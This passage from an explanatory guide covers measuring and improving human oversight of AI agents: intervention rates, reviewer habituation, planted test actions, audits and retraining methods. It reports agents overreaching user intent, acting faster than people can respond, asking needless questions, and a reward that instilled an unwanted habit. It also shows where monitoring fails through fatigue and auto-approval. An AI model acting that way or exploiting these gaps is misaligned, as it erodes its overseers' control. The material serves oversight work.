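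The formula also shows how the intervention rate can fall when the agent has not changed. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are bad and the supervisors never raise a false alarm. If their catch rate drops from 17% to 5%, as it did over the testers' sessions, the intervention rate drops from 0.85% to 0.25%. The share of all actions that are both bad and approved rises from 4.15% to 4.75%, even though the drop in interventions would look like a 70% improvement on a dashboard.

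### Why the catch rate changes

People sometimes miss a bad action because the approval screen gives them too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. One such request was to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but allows any code hidden in that file to run. In 80 of the reports, including a few of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

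Other supervisors stop checking requests closely. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. Their repeated approvals may not show that they trusted the agent or agreed with it. If a retailer loosened its controls because supervisors had approved the last 500 refunds, it could be relying on approvals they gave because they were tired.

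Attention also varies with what people have to check. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users click through requests by reflex. However, plans give people more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, so users would probably reject them more often even if they read everything with equal care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not.

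*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to shared software projects. With all the reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience at the time, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals rose less between the first and second half of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

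Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers acted out of habit as their workload grew, because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and less to comment on. The value of *r* for requested changes halved, and nobody knows how much of that came from *f* and how much from *s*.

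When an agent improves, its supervisors can start to miss a larger share of its errors. Psychologists who study airport security and cancer screening have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, because they grow more reluctant to report anything.

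In a hypothetical case, the retailer retrains its agent and the share of refunds that are bad falls from 10% to 2%. Supervisors now see so few bad refunds that the share they catch falls from 60% to 30%. If there are no false alarms, the intervention rate falls tenfold, from 6% to 0.6%, although the agent's rate of bad refunds has fallen only fivefold. The share of refunds that are bad and get paid has fallen by less than two thirds, from 4% to 1.4%.

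Sending more actions to reviewers may not help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models two safeguards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second can be less safe, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch the dangerous action. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and the best number of referrals depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire. The result fits the decline in refusals among Anthropic's testers.

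### When a higher rate means better supervision

Suppose 5% of the refunds are bad and supervisors wrongly intervene in 1% of the good ones. If they catch a fifth of the bad refunds, they intervene in about 2% of all cases. After the supervisors are trained, they catch four fifths and intervene in about 5%. Their intervention rate more than doubles, while the share of refunds that are bad and still get paid falls from 4% to 1%.

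Something similar may explain why experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more than new users do, even though they also auto-approve its actions more often. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that full auto-approval was about twice as common among users with 750 completed sessions as among those with fewer than 50. Experienced users also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often per turn as users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

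Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The first method produces records of denials and the second records of interruptions, so comparing only interruptions makes some of this change in method look like a change in how often people intervene.

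Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings started everyone on manual approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. The higher interruption rate is consistent with better supervision, but confirming that would require measuring the mistakes users missed.

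Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons for interrupting also shows why the rate is not simply a count of errors:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Possible fault in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often, though the user may have left something out |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Yes, in the model, the scaffold or the connection |
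| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | None |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | None |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | None |
| Reasons outside these groups | 32% | Unknown |

Interruptions of a faultless agent count towards *q* in the formula, even though the user has made no mistake. A team that wants to measure errors should remove these interruptions before calculating the rate, but a team that wants to measure how much human time the agent requires should include them.

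A fall in interventions is more convincing evidence that an agent has improved when a separate measure also shows better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The success rate would probably not have risen that much if staff had merely stopped paying attention. The evidence is limited because Anthropic used Claude to judge both how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded, and because the intervention figure covers all sessions while the reported success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

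The share of sessions with an intervention could also rise because users give the agent longer jobs, which contain more opportunities to intervene. In an earlier test of auto mode, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, a session with ten harmless actions has about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session with 100 has about a 33% chance.

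The set of actions that reach a person can also change. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything. If such rules remove mostly harmless requests, a larger share of the remaining ones will be bad and the intervention rate should rise. If they remove dangerous requests too, the rate may fall while more harmful actions run without review. The retailer faces the same problem if it changes the £100 limit above which supervisors review refunds.

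### Planted actions and random audits

In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe having checked an agent's work less carefully, but they might not have recognised this as it happened. The retailer therefore can't rely on supervisors to report their own lapses and needs to measure the catch rate independently.

It can plant bad refunds among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands. The payment tool must ignore any approval of a planted refund, and nobody should retrain the agent on a refund it never proposed. The supervisors should know that tests take place, but not which refunds are tests. Twenty planted refunds are too few, because if supervisors deny ten of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If they deny 100 out of 200, the range narrows to about 43–57%. The planted refunds should also be as hard to recognise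 as real bad ones, because supervisors who spot a £900 refund for a £12 whisk may still overlook a payment to the wrong card.

It is less clear whether planted actions keep people alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what a second screener achieved. A retailer that wants to catch more bad refunds, rather than measure how many it catches, may do better to have a second supervisor review expensive refunds.

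A random audit of refunds that nobody stopped measures the misses directly. Suppose the retailer has grown, and its supervisors review 2,000 refunds in a week and deny 60, a rate of 3%. A check upholds 40 of these denials and overturns 20. Auditors then examine a random 200 of the 1,940 refunds that supervisors allowed, and find that eight, or 4%, were bad. About 78 bad refunds therefore got through that week. Together with the 40 that supervisors caught, this makes 118, and all three unknowns follow:

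$$f=\frac{118}{2000}=5.9\%\qquad s=\frac{40}{118}=34\%\qquad q=\frac{20}{1882}=1.1\%$$

The audit result is uncertain, because eight cases out of 200 could reflect a true rate of roughly 2–8%. This puts the share of bad refunds between about 4% and 9.5%, and the catch rate between about 21% and 50%. Still, the audit showed the retailer that its supervisors probably miss at least half of the bad refunds, which it could not have learned from the 60 denials. The 2% sample in its original record-keeping plan would have supplied only 39 refunds a week. Even if none of those were bad, the true rate could still be about 7%.

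Auditors also miss problems. Two readers working for Zhang and colleagues independently checked the same 80 test conversations without seeing the automatic grades. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight. They disagreed on eight more, and in seven of those one reader had overlooked a real defect. An audit by one person therefore gives a minimum for the number of misses, and the retailer should have two people read at least part of the sample.

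Developers can measure an automatic safeguard more easily because they can run it on stored actions. In its earlier test of auto mode, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of the 52, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had denied each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the test left out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may miss a larger share of unnoticed cases.

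Audits should include actions that finished before anyone could respond. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of incidents, describes agents that completed consequential actions faster than a person could reasonably react. Such actions do not belong in the intervention rate, because no one could have intervened, but an account of the agent's faults would be seriously incomplete without them.

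### Splitting the rate and following it over time

An overall rate can rise while the rate for every type of task falls. In this invented example, the agent proposes 2,000 refunds each month:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted goods | 16 denials of 1,600 (1%) | 8 denials of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Faulty goods | 20 denials of 400 (5%) | 40 denials of 1,000 (4%) |
| All refunds | 36 denials of 2,000 (1.8%) | 48 denials of 2,000 (2.4%) |

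Supervisors denied a smaller share of both types of claim in June, but claims about faulty goods, which they deny more often, made up more of the total. Supervision can also vary between tasks. In Anthropic's February study, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, measured on the interface that the company sells to other developers. A low intervention rate on complex tasks could therefore mean that fewer people were watching.

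The retailer should also separate interventions by severity. If supervisors become stricter about the wording of letters but miss more payments to the wrong card, the total number of interventions may stay the same while losses grow. Audits can focus on severe cases by sampling more of the expensive refunds, as long as the calculation of the overall rate corrects for the oversampling.

Splitting intervention rates by reviewer shows whether one supervisor has stopped objecting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, and moving them between tasks to limit fatigue. Yu and colleagues recommend a second look at long runs of approvals. If a supervisor normally denies 3% of refunds, the chance of no denials in any given 200 consecutive requests is about 0.2%, so such a run is worth checking, though it may have an innocent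 cause, such as a week of very simple claims.

Five supervisors, four types of task and three levels of severity make 60 combinations, so the busy week above averages about one denial per combination. The retailer would have to combine several months of data or use fewer categories.

To avoid reacting to every small movement, it can plot the weekly rate on a control chart, a method that factories use to distinguish ordinary variation from a real change. The centre line is the average rate over a stable period, $\bar p$, and the limits lie three standard deviations on either side:

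$$\bar p\pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

*n* is the number of actions per week. With 2,000 actions and an average rate of 3%, the standard deviation is about 0.38 percentage points, which puts the limits at about 1.9% and 4.1%. A weekly count of 38 to 82 denials is therefore ordinary variation. If nothing has changed, only about three weeks in a thousand should fall outside the limits.

The limits assume that each action has the same chance of an intervention and that the actions are independent. Refund claims are often not independent, since one bad batch of coffee machines can produce 30 similar claims in a few days. The rate then varies more than the formula predicts, and the chart gives too many warnings. The retailer can reduce this problem by counting related claims as one case or by basing the limits on the week-to-week variation it has observed.

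A control chart is also slow to detect gradual decline. If the true rate fell from 3% to 2.5%, perhaps because supervisors were losing concentration, it would typically take around half a year for a week to fall below the lower limit. A second chart showing the results of planted refunds would help to explain such a fall, provided there are enough planted refunds. When a week has only 30 denials, the retailer should check that chart first. If supervisors are also denying fewer of the planted refunds, the retailer has a problem with its supervision and should not credit the agent with the lower rate.

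## Deciding whether to retrain, revise a policy or add a rule

Once the retailer has checked its records and estimated how many bad refunds its supervisors miss, it knows roughly how often the agent goes wrong. It still has to find out why. Six questions, asked in this order, separate the causes:

1. Was the intervention right?
2. Does a written rule cover the case?
3. Did the agent follow that rule?
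4. Did the agent have the facts it needed?
5. Does the fault survive a change of prompt or scaffold?
6. Does the fault recur across tasks and users?

The order puts easier remedies before harder ones and prevents some mistakes. For example, a retailer that began by asking whether a fault recurs might find that the agent consistently pays a certain kind of claim and retrain it to stop, even though the claims were valid and the supervisors were wrong to intervene.

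Suppose the supervisors intervened 400 times in two months. (All figures for the retailer are again invented.)

| Question | Records settled here | Records left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the intervention right? | 40 disputed or mistaken | 360 | Decide what the retailer wants, or change nothing |
| Does a rule cover the case? | 60 uncovered | 300 | Add a rule |
| Did the agent follow it? | 90 compliant but rejected | 210 | Revise the rule |
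| Did it have the facts? | 50 tool faults | 160 | Repair the tool |
| Does the fault survive a change of prompt or scaffold? | 70 that vanish once the agent sees the order history | 90 | Change the scaffold |
| Does it recur? | 90 that recur | 0 | Retrain |

Only 90 of the 400 records call for retraining. If the retailer trained the agent to copy all 400 decisions, the 90 compliant cases would teach it to disobey rules still in its instructions, and the 50 tool faults might teach it to refuse customers whose orders had failed to load.

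### Faults in the rules

A second review overturned 25 of the 40 disputed or mistaken interventions, and those 25 require no change to the agent. In the other 15, the reviewers disagreed about what the agent should have done, and more records would not settle the question.

Two studies of the same simulated airline illustrate this kind of dispute. The airline's written rule offers compensation to certain passengers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. Agents refused compensation to passengers who complained but wanted to keep their flight, although the answer key required payment. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) treat the answer key as what the airline really wants, which makes the rule wrong. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) considers both readings of the rule defensible, so the key records only one person's preference.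 At a real airline, a manager would have to decide who should get compensation before anyone could sensibly rewrite the rule or retrain the agent.

Sometimes a record seems to show a breach only because the reviewer and the agent read a vague rule differently. Under Cao's test, a case qualifies if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or doesn't cover the point, and a competent person could reasonably have made the same decision. Seven of the airline's 50 tasks met this test. Three models succeeded in 37% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 51% at the others. GPT-5, the best of the three on the other tasks, dropped the most, by 32 percentage points. A team that blamed the models for these failures would have concluded that its strongest model needed the most retraining.

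In the benchmark's retail section, Cao found two gaps in the rules, but neither caused a failure because the shop's software rejected any action the gaps might have allowed. The airline's software did not check whether a passenger qualified for compensation. With only two businesses to compare, Cao can't separate the effect of stricter software from that of simpler rules. Still, the retailer should check whether its payment tool already closes a gap before writing a new rule.

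In the invented example, most of the 60 uncovered cases involve a refund to a card other than the one used to pay. The reviewers agree that the agent should not make such refunds, so the retailer can add a rule. Deciding the cases one by one would be riskier, because training examples taken from separate decisions could contradict each other. When the maintainers of Cao's benchmark changed individual tasks instead of the airline's rules, they gave opposite answers to two tasks that depended on the same clause.

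In the 90 compliant cases, the agent followed the rule, but the reviewers still agreed with the denial. The retailer now sends faulty machines for repair first, but the written rule still promises a refund. Choi and colleagues distinguish these "alignment failures", in which the agent obeys a written rule that is wrong, from "execution failures", in which it breaks the rule.

A denial without an explanation does little to show which clause is wrong. Choi and colleagues gave an agent a memory in which a second model recorded how to interpret each rule, and updated it after every task. On new airline cases with a faulty rule, the agent succeeded 1% of the time without the memory and 31% of the time when the updates used only pass or fail results. Adding an explanation raised this to 74%, and clarifications written by people raised it to 90%. The explanations described what the agent should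 have done, so they supplied much of the answer, as a supervisor does by typing "repair first now".

### Testing a suspected cause by replay

In the remaining 210 records, the agent broke a clear rule, but it may have lacked a fact it needed. The log shows that in 50 of them the order lookup failed or returned another customer's order. Other causes are harder to identify from a log. *Co-Harness* (2026) has a language model choose one root cause for each failed run from a list of six. Five are faults in the agent's set-up, such as an ambiguous prompt or an overflowing memory, and the sixth is an error by the agent. This sorts records quickly, but each label is only a guess. *DoVer* (2025) tests such a guess by editing the run at the suspected step, replaying it and checking whether the result changes.

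A replay that changes an agent's action needs a control. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents paid refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock. For 62 failed runs, they restored the exact state before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue. They then compared the result with replays from the same step that kept the original action.

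They had selected failures that the agent rarely escaped. With nothing changed, it succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average when it restarted from its first irreversible action, and 28% of the time when it restarted from a random step. At the 28% rate, about 44 of the retailer's 160 remaining breaches would disappear in a single replay without any remedy.

The agent can look up a customer's past orders and returns but often doesn't, and the retailer suspects that this causes many of the 160 breaches. The agent needs that history to apply some rules, such as the limit of one goodwill refund a year. The retailer replays each breach ten times from the same point, five times unchanged and five times with the history already in the agent's context. It counts showing the history as a remedy only if the agent repeats the breach in at least four of the unchanged replays and in at most one of the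 replays with the history. Seventy breaches meet this test, and in the other 90 the agent breaks the rule with or without the history.

Displaying the history is quicker than retraining and easier to undo, even if the agent's failure to look it up could be called a fault in the model. Canale and Soulis found something similar in 33 failures where part of the information was in an image. In 17 of them, the agent had never opened an image, and these failures were easier to repair than the rest, often by making the agent open the image.

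The restored context must match what the agent could have seen at the time. If the retailer replays a March case with today's order history, the history will include the supervisor's decision, and the agent may follow it. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore assesses which restored contexts are good enough for analysis before drawing conclusions from them.

The kind of failure partly indicates which remedy will work. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, using nearly 0.9 million runs with four models and nine benchmarks. The "intervention" in the title is a change to the agent's set-up, not an act by a supervisor. They changed one thing at a time: the model, a set of added instructions, the scaffold or the computing budget. When an action had failed with an error, a scaffold that returned the error to the model and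 allowed up to three retries fixed 34% of the runs, compared with 18% for the best alternative that kept the same model. Failures caused by missing knowledge or weak reasoning needed a stronger model. Added instructions did not reliably repair failures to follow a procedure, as their average advantage over the other remedies was 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.7 to 14.5.

Returning error messages to an agent helps only if the software produces them. In one of the benchmarks, an agent made a payment whose conditions had not been met, and the software accepted it without an error. A written instruction to check the conditions before paying raised the success rate on that benchmark by 13 to 15 points, and error messages did not raise it further. The retailer's payment tool also accepts late refunds without an error, so the retailer should try such an instruction before it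 retrains the agent.

In 60% of the comparisons made by Jin and colleagues, no single remedy led to success. They did not test retraining the same model, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. The retailer also identified its 90 retraining cases by elimination, so it has good reason to try retraining but no proof that it will work.

### A study of needless questions

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) followed one fault, asking a question when the request is clear, from the agent's scaffold to its weights. Their agent receives a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items, and must either act on one item or ask one question. Each request appears twice in the same words, with one list that makes it clear and another that makes it ambiguous.

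Despite the title, a program issued the interventions. It had the correct answer to every request and recorded whether to intervene, the type of fault and the right action. An independent person who judged 60 episodes agreed closely with the program (kappa = 0.90).

The method needs models that sometimes ask needlessly and sometimes act. Of 13 model families, only five qualified: Qwen2.5-3B, gemma-2-2b, OLMo-3-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Phi-4. The others nearly always asked, nearly always acted or ignored the required reply format. Phi-4 asked needlessly on about 36% of clear requests, and the other four qualifying models did so on about 84–90%.

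The researchers had first planned to study a different fault. In 45–67% of episodes, three models asked a legitimate question, received the answer and asked again. The scaffold had left the agent's own question out of its next prompt. When the researchers put it back, the repeated questions stopped in both models they tested. Retraining the models first might have taught them never to ask a second question, even when one was needed.

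Qwen still asked needless questions after this change, so the researchers tried a prompt that told it not to. Over three sets of 200 episodes, interventions rose from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82. The researchers tested only one instruction on one small model.

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One detected whether the model was about to ask a question, and another detected whether the request was ambiguous. Shifting the activity along the direction found by the first probe turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Shifting it along random directions changed at most one case in any model. The random shifts were smaller, however, which weakens the comparison. At a comparable setting, the learned direction changed only 12–20% of cases in four of the model families and 75% in Phi-4.

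In the same four families, the second probe classified requests as clear even when the model then asked about them. Changing that internal signal made almost no difference in the two families where the researchers tried it. Training these models to recognise ambiguity would therefore probably target the wrong part. In Phi-4, the signal was weaker before needless questions, so such training might help.

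The probes also allowed the model to be corrected while it ran, without changing its weights. This "steering" shifted the model's internal activity only when the request appeared clear and the model was about to ask a question. In Qwen, interventions fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2. These counts cover only the episodes that a simulated overseer chose to watch, but failures across all episodes also fell by 74–83%. The agent still asked nearly all of its legitimate questions, though it acted on two to four more of every hundred ambiguous requests. A retailer that rents its model from another company usually can't use steering, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

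Zavattari and colleagues judge each remedy by the burden *B* on the simulated overseer:

$$B=\frac{W+2I}{N}$$

*N* is the number of episodes, *W* the number watched and *I* the number of interventions. In one run with Phi-4, the simulated overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, so the burden was (61 + 20)/200, or 0.405. After a change to the model's weights, the burden fell 28%, to 0.290, while total failures fell 64%, from 28 to 10. Most of the burden came from watching, which the simulation reduces only gradually after a failure. The formula also leaves out failures in unwatched episodes and gives a needless question the same weight as shipping the wrong draft. Because it measures the burden of supervision, a team also needs the count of failures to tell whether the agent has improved.

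Finally, the researchers retrained each model in two ways, both using the same corrections and examples of the model's own good replies. Behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded actions, adjusted all of the model's layers, while the localised edit adjusted only those around the point where steering had worked. To pass, a retrained model had to cut both interventions and burden by at least half, lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and keep its score on a general test within five points.

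| Model | Localised edit: runs passed | Behaviour cloning: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Behaviour cloning was the safer choice for models other than Qwen. It made Qwen ask 11 to 14 fewer legitimate questions in each run. Qwen also asked again after receiving an answer in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, although the scaffold now showed it its earlier question. The scaffold caused the repeated questions in one version of the agent and the weights caused them in another, so a team should repeat its scaffold tests after retraining.

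The localised edit failed worst in gemma, which stopped asking questions and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests. It had learned never to ask, instead of asking only when a request is ambiguous. A refund agent trained mostly on denials could similarly learn to refuse too often. The researchers twice wrote down a rule to predict which method would suit a new model, and both rules failed.

The study is a single preprint about an artificial task. Its models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and one of its two human annotators was the first author. The percentages may not apply to a refund agent. The order in which the researchers recommend trying remedies (scaffold, prompt, steering, weights) is more likely to apply generally, because each step requires fewer resources and is easier to reverse than the next.

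### Whether the fault recurs

A fault that survives changes to the prompt and scaffold may still be confined to one product or one customer's unusual wording. Choi and colleagues check for this with "sister tasks", variations on a failed case. One removes the distractions, another presents the same problem with different details (often for another customer), and a third adds complications. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 66% of its attempts at the original airline tasks but only 1% of its attempts at the sister tasks, which all involved a faulty rule. The gap is this large partly because the researchers had looked for faulty rules among tasks that this model and three others consistently failed.

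The retailer's 90 remaining breaches involve 84 customers and 11 kinds of product. In most of them, the agent treated a customer's disappointment as a product fault and applied the 60-day limit instead of the 30-day one. It made the same mistake in sister tasks about toasters and knives, so the retailer has grounds to retrain it. If all 90 had involved one coffee machine whose product page promised "piping hot" coffee, correcting the page might have been enough.

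A cluster of cases can also mislead. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins in their metaphors. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

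When OpenAI compared outputs from training, it found that the reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with goblins or gremlins in them, though the pattern had looked like an effect of the personality's prompt. During training, mentions also rose in nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, yet GPT‑5.5, which never offered it, mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor had. Removing the prompt stopped most of the visible cases but left the cause in the weights. A team that finds a cluster should therefore also measure how often the fault occurs outside it.

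Once the retailer has grouped its records by cause, it should choose one remedy for each group. Jin and colleagues tried a system that predicted the type of failure for each task and picked a remedy to match. It succeeded in 40% of tasks, compared with 45% for a single set-up used for all tasks. Deciding once for each benchmark worked better. They ran a small model and a stronger one on 20 tasks with known answers, and switched the whole benchmark to the stronger model only if it scored higher. This gave an average score of 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and cost 36% less.

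### When a fault is worth fixing

Some faults cost less than their remedies. Let *n* be the number of bad refunds of one kind that the retailer pays each month, *L* the average loss on each and *e* the share that a remedy would prevent. Let *h* be the monthly harm that the remedy causes, *K* its initial cost and *T* the number of months it will remain in use. The remedy pays for itself if

$$T(neL-h)>K$$

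Suppose the supervisors catch half of the breaches that call for retraining. They stopped 90 in two months, so another 90 got through, or 45 a month. At £80 each, these cost £3,600 a month. If retraining would prevent 70% of them, it would save £2,520 a month. If the retrained agent also refused some valid claims, at a cost of £500 a month, the net saving would be £2,020 a month. If retraining and testing cost £15,000, the retailer would recover that in about seven and a half months. A retailer that expects to replace the model in six months should probably not retrain it.

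Displaying the order history is far easier to justify. If supervisors also catch half of the breaches it would prevent, another 35 get through each month and cost £2,800. If this change to the scaffold costs £1,000 and prevents nearly all of them, it would pay for itself in about two weeks.

The formula works less well for a rare, severe event, because *n* is unknown. Suppose the agent pays £9,000 instead of £90 once in 2,000 refunds. Based on that one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 79,000 to one in 360, which puts the expected loss on the next 2,000 refunds between about £225 and £50,000. The retailer can't retrain the agent on one example with any confidence, but it can make the payment tool reject any refund larger than the price of the order. This limit takes perhaps an hour to add and blocks almost no valid refunds, so it makes sense even if the expected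 loss is only about £225.

A mild fault, such as a verbal habit, justifies waiting for more evidence, as long as someone keeps tracking how often it occurs. After the launch of GPT‑5.1, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but it did not consider the level alarming. It looked for the cause only when a later model used such words even more. By the time it found the faulty reward, GPT‑5.5 was already in training, so the delay let one more model learn the habit.

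OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but these changes could only help later training. For GPT‑5.5, it added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. A rule can serve as a stopgap during retraining. The retailer could tell its agent that disappointing performance alone does not count as a fault, after testing on stored cases that the instruction doesn't make its decisions worse. It could also send every claim for faulty goods made between 31 and 60 days after purchase to a supervisor, which takes more staff time but does not rely on the agent to follow the instruction.

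The retailer should record which fault a stopgap covers and what result would justify removing it. Otherwise, the instruction may stay in the prompt for years after everyone has forgotten its purpose. A successful stopgap also reduces new breaches, which leaves fewer new training examples, so the retailer should save the 90 records and their sister tasks before it adds the instruction. To test whether retraining has worked, it will need to run the new model on them without the instruction. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without its goblin instruction, which allows the same kind of test. The limit on refunds larger than the order can stay in place after retraining, because it has almost no drawbacks and the new model may still make that mistake.

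## Algorithms for retraining on corrections, and their tests on robots

The retailer has 90 records in which its agent broke a clear rule, usually by treating a customer's disappointment as a product fault. The simplest way to retrain the agent is behaviour cloning, which trains it to copy an expert's recorded actions. Researchers used this method in the 1980s to keep cars in their lanes. Much of the later work on learning from corrections also comes from robotics, where a person can take over the controls at any moment.

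### Why copying an expert can fail

In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect player that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The program sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle, because no recording showed how to escape from that position. More recordings did not help, since they contained the same early jumps. An AI agent that handles refunds can fail in a similar way. Experienced staff rarely open the wrong order, so recordings of their work contain few examples of noticing that mistake and recovering from it.

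The experiment comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who also set out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. *J*(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy π, and *J*(π\*) is the expert's. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. Then

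$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The chance that the learner makes a mistake during a run of *T* steps is about *T*ε, and the first mistake can spoil up to *T* steps, so the expected extra cost can reach about *T*²ε. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, yet its expected extra cost can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible total of 100. If every mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected extra cost would be at most 0.1.

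This bound describes the worst case, but errors do compound in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. An error makes the later outputs wrong until another error cancels it, so for the same *T* and ε, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

The bound improves if ε measures disagreement in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

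$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake adds at most 1, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If it can add 5, the bound is 0.5. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, *u* is 100 and the bound is 10 again. For the refund agent, *u* is small for opening the wrong order, which a supervisor can close, and large for sending money to a fraudster.

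### How DAgger collects the missing examples

To get the better bound, the learner needs examples of what the expert would do in the learner's own situations. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects them in rounds:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first version of the learner on those examples.
2. Let the latest version attempt the task, and record every situation it reaches.
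3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and train a new version on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best on a separate test.

In step 2, the expert can choose some of the actions, which keeps an early version of the learner from spending whole runs in situations that a better version would never reach. At each time step of round *i*, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise. In the simplest form, $\beta_i$ is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

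DAgger's guarantee is about *uT*ε plus a constant that does not grow with *T*, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. Here ε is the error of the best available policy over the situations from all rounds. It may be higher than the ε for behaviour cloning because messy situations are harder to learn. If it rose from 0.001 to 0.01 and *u* was 5, the main term would be 5, half the cloning bound.

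In a racing game on a track without barriers, a learner trained only on an expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because most of the laps looked alike. DAgger added one lap of training data per round, or about 1,000 images labeled with the correct steering. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

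DAgger is awkward to use on a real car. The expert must either indicate how she would steer while the learner drives, or share the wheel with the learner while control switches between them at random. People steer by feeling how the car responds, so the steering they provide is worse when they don't have steady control. Letting a partly trained learner drive is also dangerous.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the decision to the person. "HG" stands for human-gated. The learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe, and she then has full control until she hands it back. The algorithm stores only the actions she takes while in control:

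```
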